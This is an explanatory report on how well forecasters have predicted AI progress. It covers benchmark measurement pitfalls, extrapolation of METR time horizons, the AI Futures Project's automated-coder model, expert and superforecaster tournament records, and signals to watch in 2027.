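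Faulty answer keys distort measurements of how fast models improve, as well as how good they are. If 6 percent of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 94 percent. Scores would stop rising at 94 even if the models kept improving, and a weaker model that reproduced the official mistakes could score higher. Checking disputed answers by hand, as *TheoPhysEval* did, avoids this but takes expert time, which gets harder to find as the questions get harder.

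Test makers can also lower a model's score by limiting its spending or its tools. A model may fail a long task because it runs out of tokens, when a paying customer would have let it continue. GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 with and without its memory, which shows how large such effects can be. Spending limits seem to lower measured ability more than they slow its growth, since Redwood Research's spending cap barely slowed the growth of time horizons.

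The wording of a request can have a similar effect, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car wash question. A benchmark that uses a plain prompt understates what a skilled user can get from the model, while one with carefully written instructions overstates what most employees will get. Some of the improvement an employer sees may therefore come from staff learning to brief an agent rather than from changes in the model.

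## What do forecasters expect, and how good is their record?

Employers deciding how much work to plan around AI agents need to know what agents will be able to do in a year or two. Forecasters predict this by extending a trend, modeling what drives it, or combining many people's predictions. Enough of their forecasts have now come due to check how well these methods work.

### Extending a trend

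Extending a trend assumes that progress will continue at its past rate, whatever is driving it. In March 2025 METR estimated that the best models had a time horizon of about an hour and that horizons were doubling every seven months. Carrying that line forward by *m* months gives

*H* = 1 hour × 2^(*m*/7)

November 2026 is 20 months after March 2025, so the trend line forecasts about seven hours. METR measured up to 27 hours, which the line would not have reached until December 2027, so the models got there about 13 months early.

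METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so this comparison is imperfect. A cleaner check uses only the January 2026 tasks. On those, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, which implied 3.3 hours for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, with a wide confidence interval that started at 5 hours, so the new tasks can't explain the whole forecast error.

The forecast was too low because it was based on the wrong period. METR had noted in its original study that horizons might have been doubling faster since 2024, perhaps every four months, but it had only a handful of models to go on. A four-month doubling time would have given 32 hours for November 2026. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to a similar mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway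 between the slower and faster trends.

METR also wrote that if its results carried over to real software work, within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would pass a working month, about 170 hours, around September 2027.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objects that many readers ignored the condition attached to the forecast. METR rated how messy its tasks were on a scale up to 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI may also improve at different rates on different kinds of work, as transistors have fallen in price faster than wind turbines, so a trend measured on tidy tasks is a forecast only for tidy tasks.

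### Modelling the causes

Extrapolating a trend can't predict when the trend will change. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to predict such changes by modelling how AI speeds up the research that improves it. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within months. Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the 2021 forecast could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years, though the blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped to write *AI 2027*.

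The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains a simple way to estimate the date. It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds programmers up, so an uplift of 1 means no help and 2 means twice the speed. The method assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate:

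*u*(*t*) = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *u*₀ is today's uplift, *t* is the number of months from now and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The table keeps the target of 20 and changes the other inputs to figures that the update also discusses.

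| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study) | 5 months | spring 2030 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

The forecast date for the Automated Coder moves by three years depending on which measurement of AI's productivity uplift is right. Users of Anthropic's strongest internal model later estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Using that figure in the last row would put the Automated Coder's arrival within three months, which is a reason to distrust such estimates.

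The group's full model, which the group also runs with time horizons or company revenue in place of uplift, includes computing power and the effect of AI on research. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three versions gave nearly the same date. But the forecasters chose the inputs by judgement, and acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. *AI 2027* described the path the team thought single most likely, but its members' median estimates were later. In December 2025 the group moved its forecast for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought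 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4 percent. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the group's new forecast, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows down much. The forecasters expect an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Before the METR report, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had expected the first milestone in about 2030.

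A three-year shift is a lot to base mainly on one heavily redacted report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which would leave less of it for a feedback loop to explain. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

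### Asking people

Combining many people's answers works when their mistakes differ enough to cancel out. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

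| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An outcome with a 9 percent probability should happen about one time in eleven, so one such surprise proves little. Here all four results exceeded expectations. But this is closer to one large forecasting mistake than four separate ones, because faster progress in language models would raise every score.

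The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about every new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the real cost was $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but still did not beat the extended trend.

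Forecasters' largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this survey, known as LEAP. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or helping substantially, by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040.

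Experts who gave low estimates wrote that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven prize problems in 25 years, and that olympiad questions need known techniques while the prize problems need new concepts. Optimists replied that a computer can check mathematics. Some estimates were low because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which some forecasters thought ruled out an early date.

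Todd's benchmark forecasts were more optimistic than most but still too low. Todd predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. Todd blames this partly on treating equal gains in percentage points as equal progress, when a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20.

### Too slow on proofs, too fast on jobs?

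The best-known predictions that erred the other way, by expecting progress too soon, came from prominent individuals. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as misses. Geoffrey Hinton expected that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei that it would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks "the loudest" predictions, so its record is better evidence about bold claims than about forecasters in general. Todd judges company leaders less harshly, saying that events they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

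Todd and most other ordinary forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A superforecaster interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because driverless cars, for example, must win approval city by city.

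But forecasters underestimated how much people would use and pay for AI. Most expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. So forecasters did not simply expect too little progress in mathematics and too much change in everyday life.

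Forecasts of reliable, unsupervised work fit the pattern better. In its August review, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, but that average covers a wide range. Second Thoughts points out that in an earlier review, the speed-up of research had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data centre construction had kept up much better. Part of that shortfall arose because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point.

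In *AI 2027*, models can also by now complete tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that these tasks are more than a hundred times as long as those that real agents complete 80 percent of the time, though up to a factor of ten of that gap could come from how the scenario uses METR's scale.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected time horizons on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the ratio nearer 20. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, horizons were a third to half as long as on METR's tasks. A forecast of one level of ability for all tasks can therefore be too low for some and too high for others.

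AI experts have repeatedly changed their forecasts. Around the start of 2026, the risk expert Malcolm Murray said that many had lengthened their timelines on realising how uneven AI's performance was (Antena 3, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*). In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his odds of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

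### The newest forecasts

Forecasters most often ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and the answer depends on the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition, which requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 percent (80 percent times 50 percent).

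Questions about what a future panel will agree on are easy to misread. An earlier LEAP report presented a forecast share of panelists as if it were a probability, so the Forecasting Research Institute revised it after critics complained.

The panel's forecasts for METR's chart are more precise, but they look odd together. When the survey opened, the longest task a model could complete 80 percent of the time took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030, which means 1.2 doublings in eight months and then another 1.2 in up to four years. Either the experts expected progress to slow very sharply in 2027, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028, and the public expected it by 2037.

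Forecasts from surveys of AI researchers also change with the year and the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The combined forecast for automating every occupation was a 50 percent chance by 2116.

Prediction platforms tend to give earlier dates. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. Bettors on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40 percent chance of achieving it by 2030, and those on Polymarket gave AGI a 9 percent chance by 2027. The platforms define AGI differently, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

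Strict wording can also keep a forecasting question open after most people would consider it settled. In mid-2026, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that Alpöge helped steer may not count.

Companies' dates are partly goals. Altman has named March 2028 as OpenAI's internal target for an automated AI researcher and said the company may miss it, according to The Gentle Light. That account includes no probability from OpenAI for the date. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt credits the company for making a prediction, tries to define it precisely enough to test, and concludes that it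 is unlikely to come true.

The most alarming forecasts are about consequences more than ability. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or a government will be overthrown. Mother Jones notes that most people who worry about such risks think they are more likely to be a few years away. Past accuracy does not help to choose between these views, because in the 2022 tournament, how well people predicted the next few years was unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw.

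AI systems now make forecasts too. In September 2026 one won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. They have done well on questions that resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still consider them worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. The AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional, because it assumes that nobody slows AI down.

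### What would tell the futures apart

Progress in 2027 could speed up, slow down, or stay fast while reliability lags. Starting from a time horizon of 27 hours, METR's current doubling time would give a horizon of about 270 hours by November 2027. A return to seven-month doublings would give about 90 hours, and two-month doublings would give about 1,700, close to a working year. METR may not have tasks long enough to distinguish a 270-hour horizon from a 1,700-hour one, so other evidence will matter. The thresholds below are rough judgements based on recent rates.

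| Evidence in 2027 | Faster | Slower | Fast but erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | Doubles in under 3 months | Doubles in 6 months or more | Doubles in about 4 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gains over 25 points at several companies | Gains under 10 points | Gains about 15 points |
| Length of real tasks that agents finish 80% of the time | Grows at least as fast as the 50% length | Hardly grows, and nor does the 50% length | Hardly grows while the 50% length keeps rising |
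| Getting new easy questions right every time | Close to 100% | Little change | Little change while scores on hard problems rise |

The "faster" column requires acceleration at several companies because a single company may just be catching up. A further steep fall in pretraining loss would also count, since Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. The strongest sign would be a company that no longer needs people to supply research ideas or check results, because reliance on human work is what most limits a feedback loop.

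A slowdown in public results would be harder to interpret, because companies could be withholding their best models or slowing their research on purpose. The AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional on companies going as fast as they can, so a slowdown would count against it only if it appeared in the internal models of companies that were still doing so.

Researchers have to repeat the same tasks and count every failure to tell whether chatbots are improving erratically. If OpenAI published success rates for a fixed mix of its researchers' tasks every few months, along with how often a second attempt gives the same result, outsiders could see whether reliability was catching up with peak ability.
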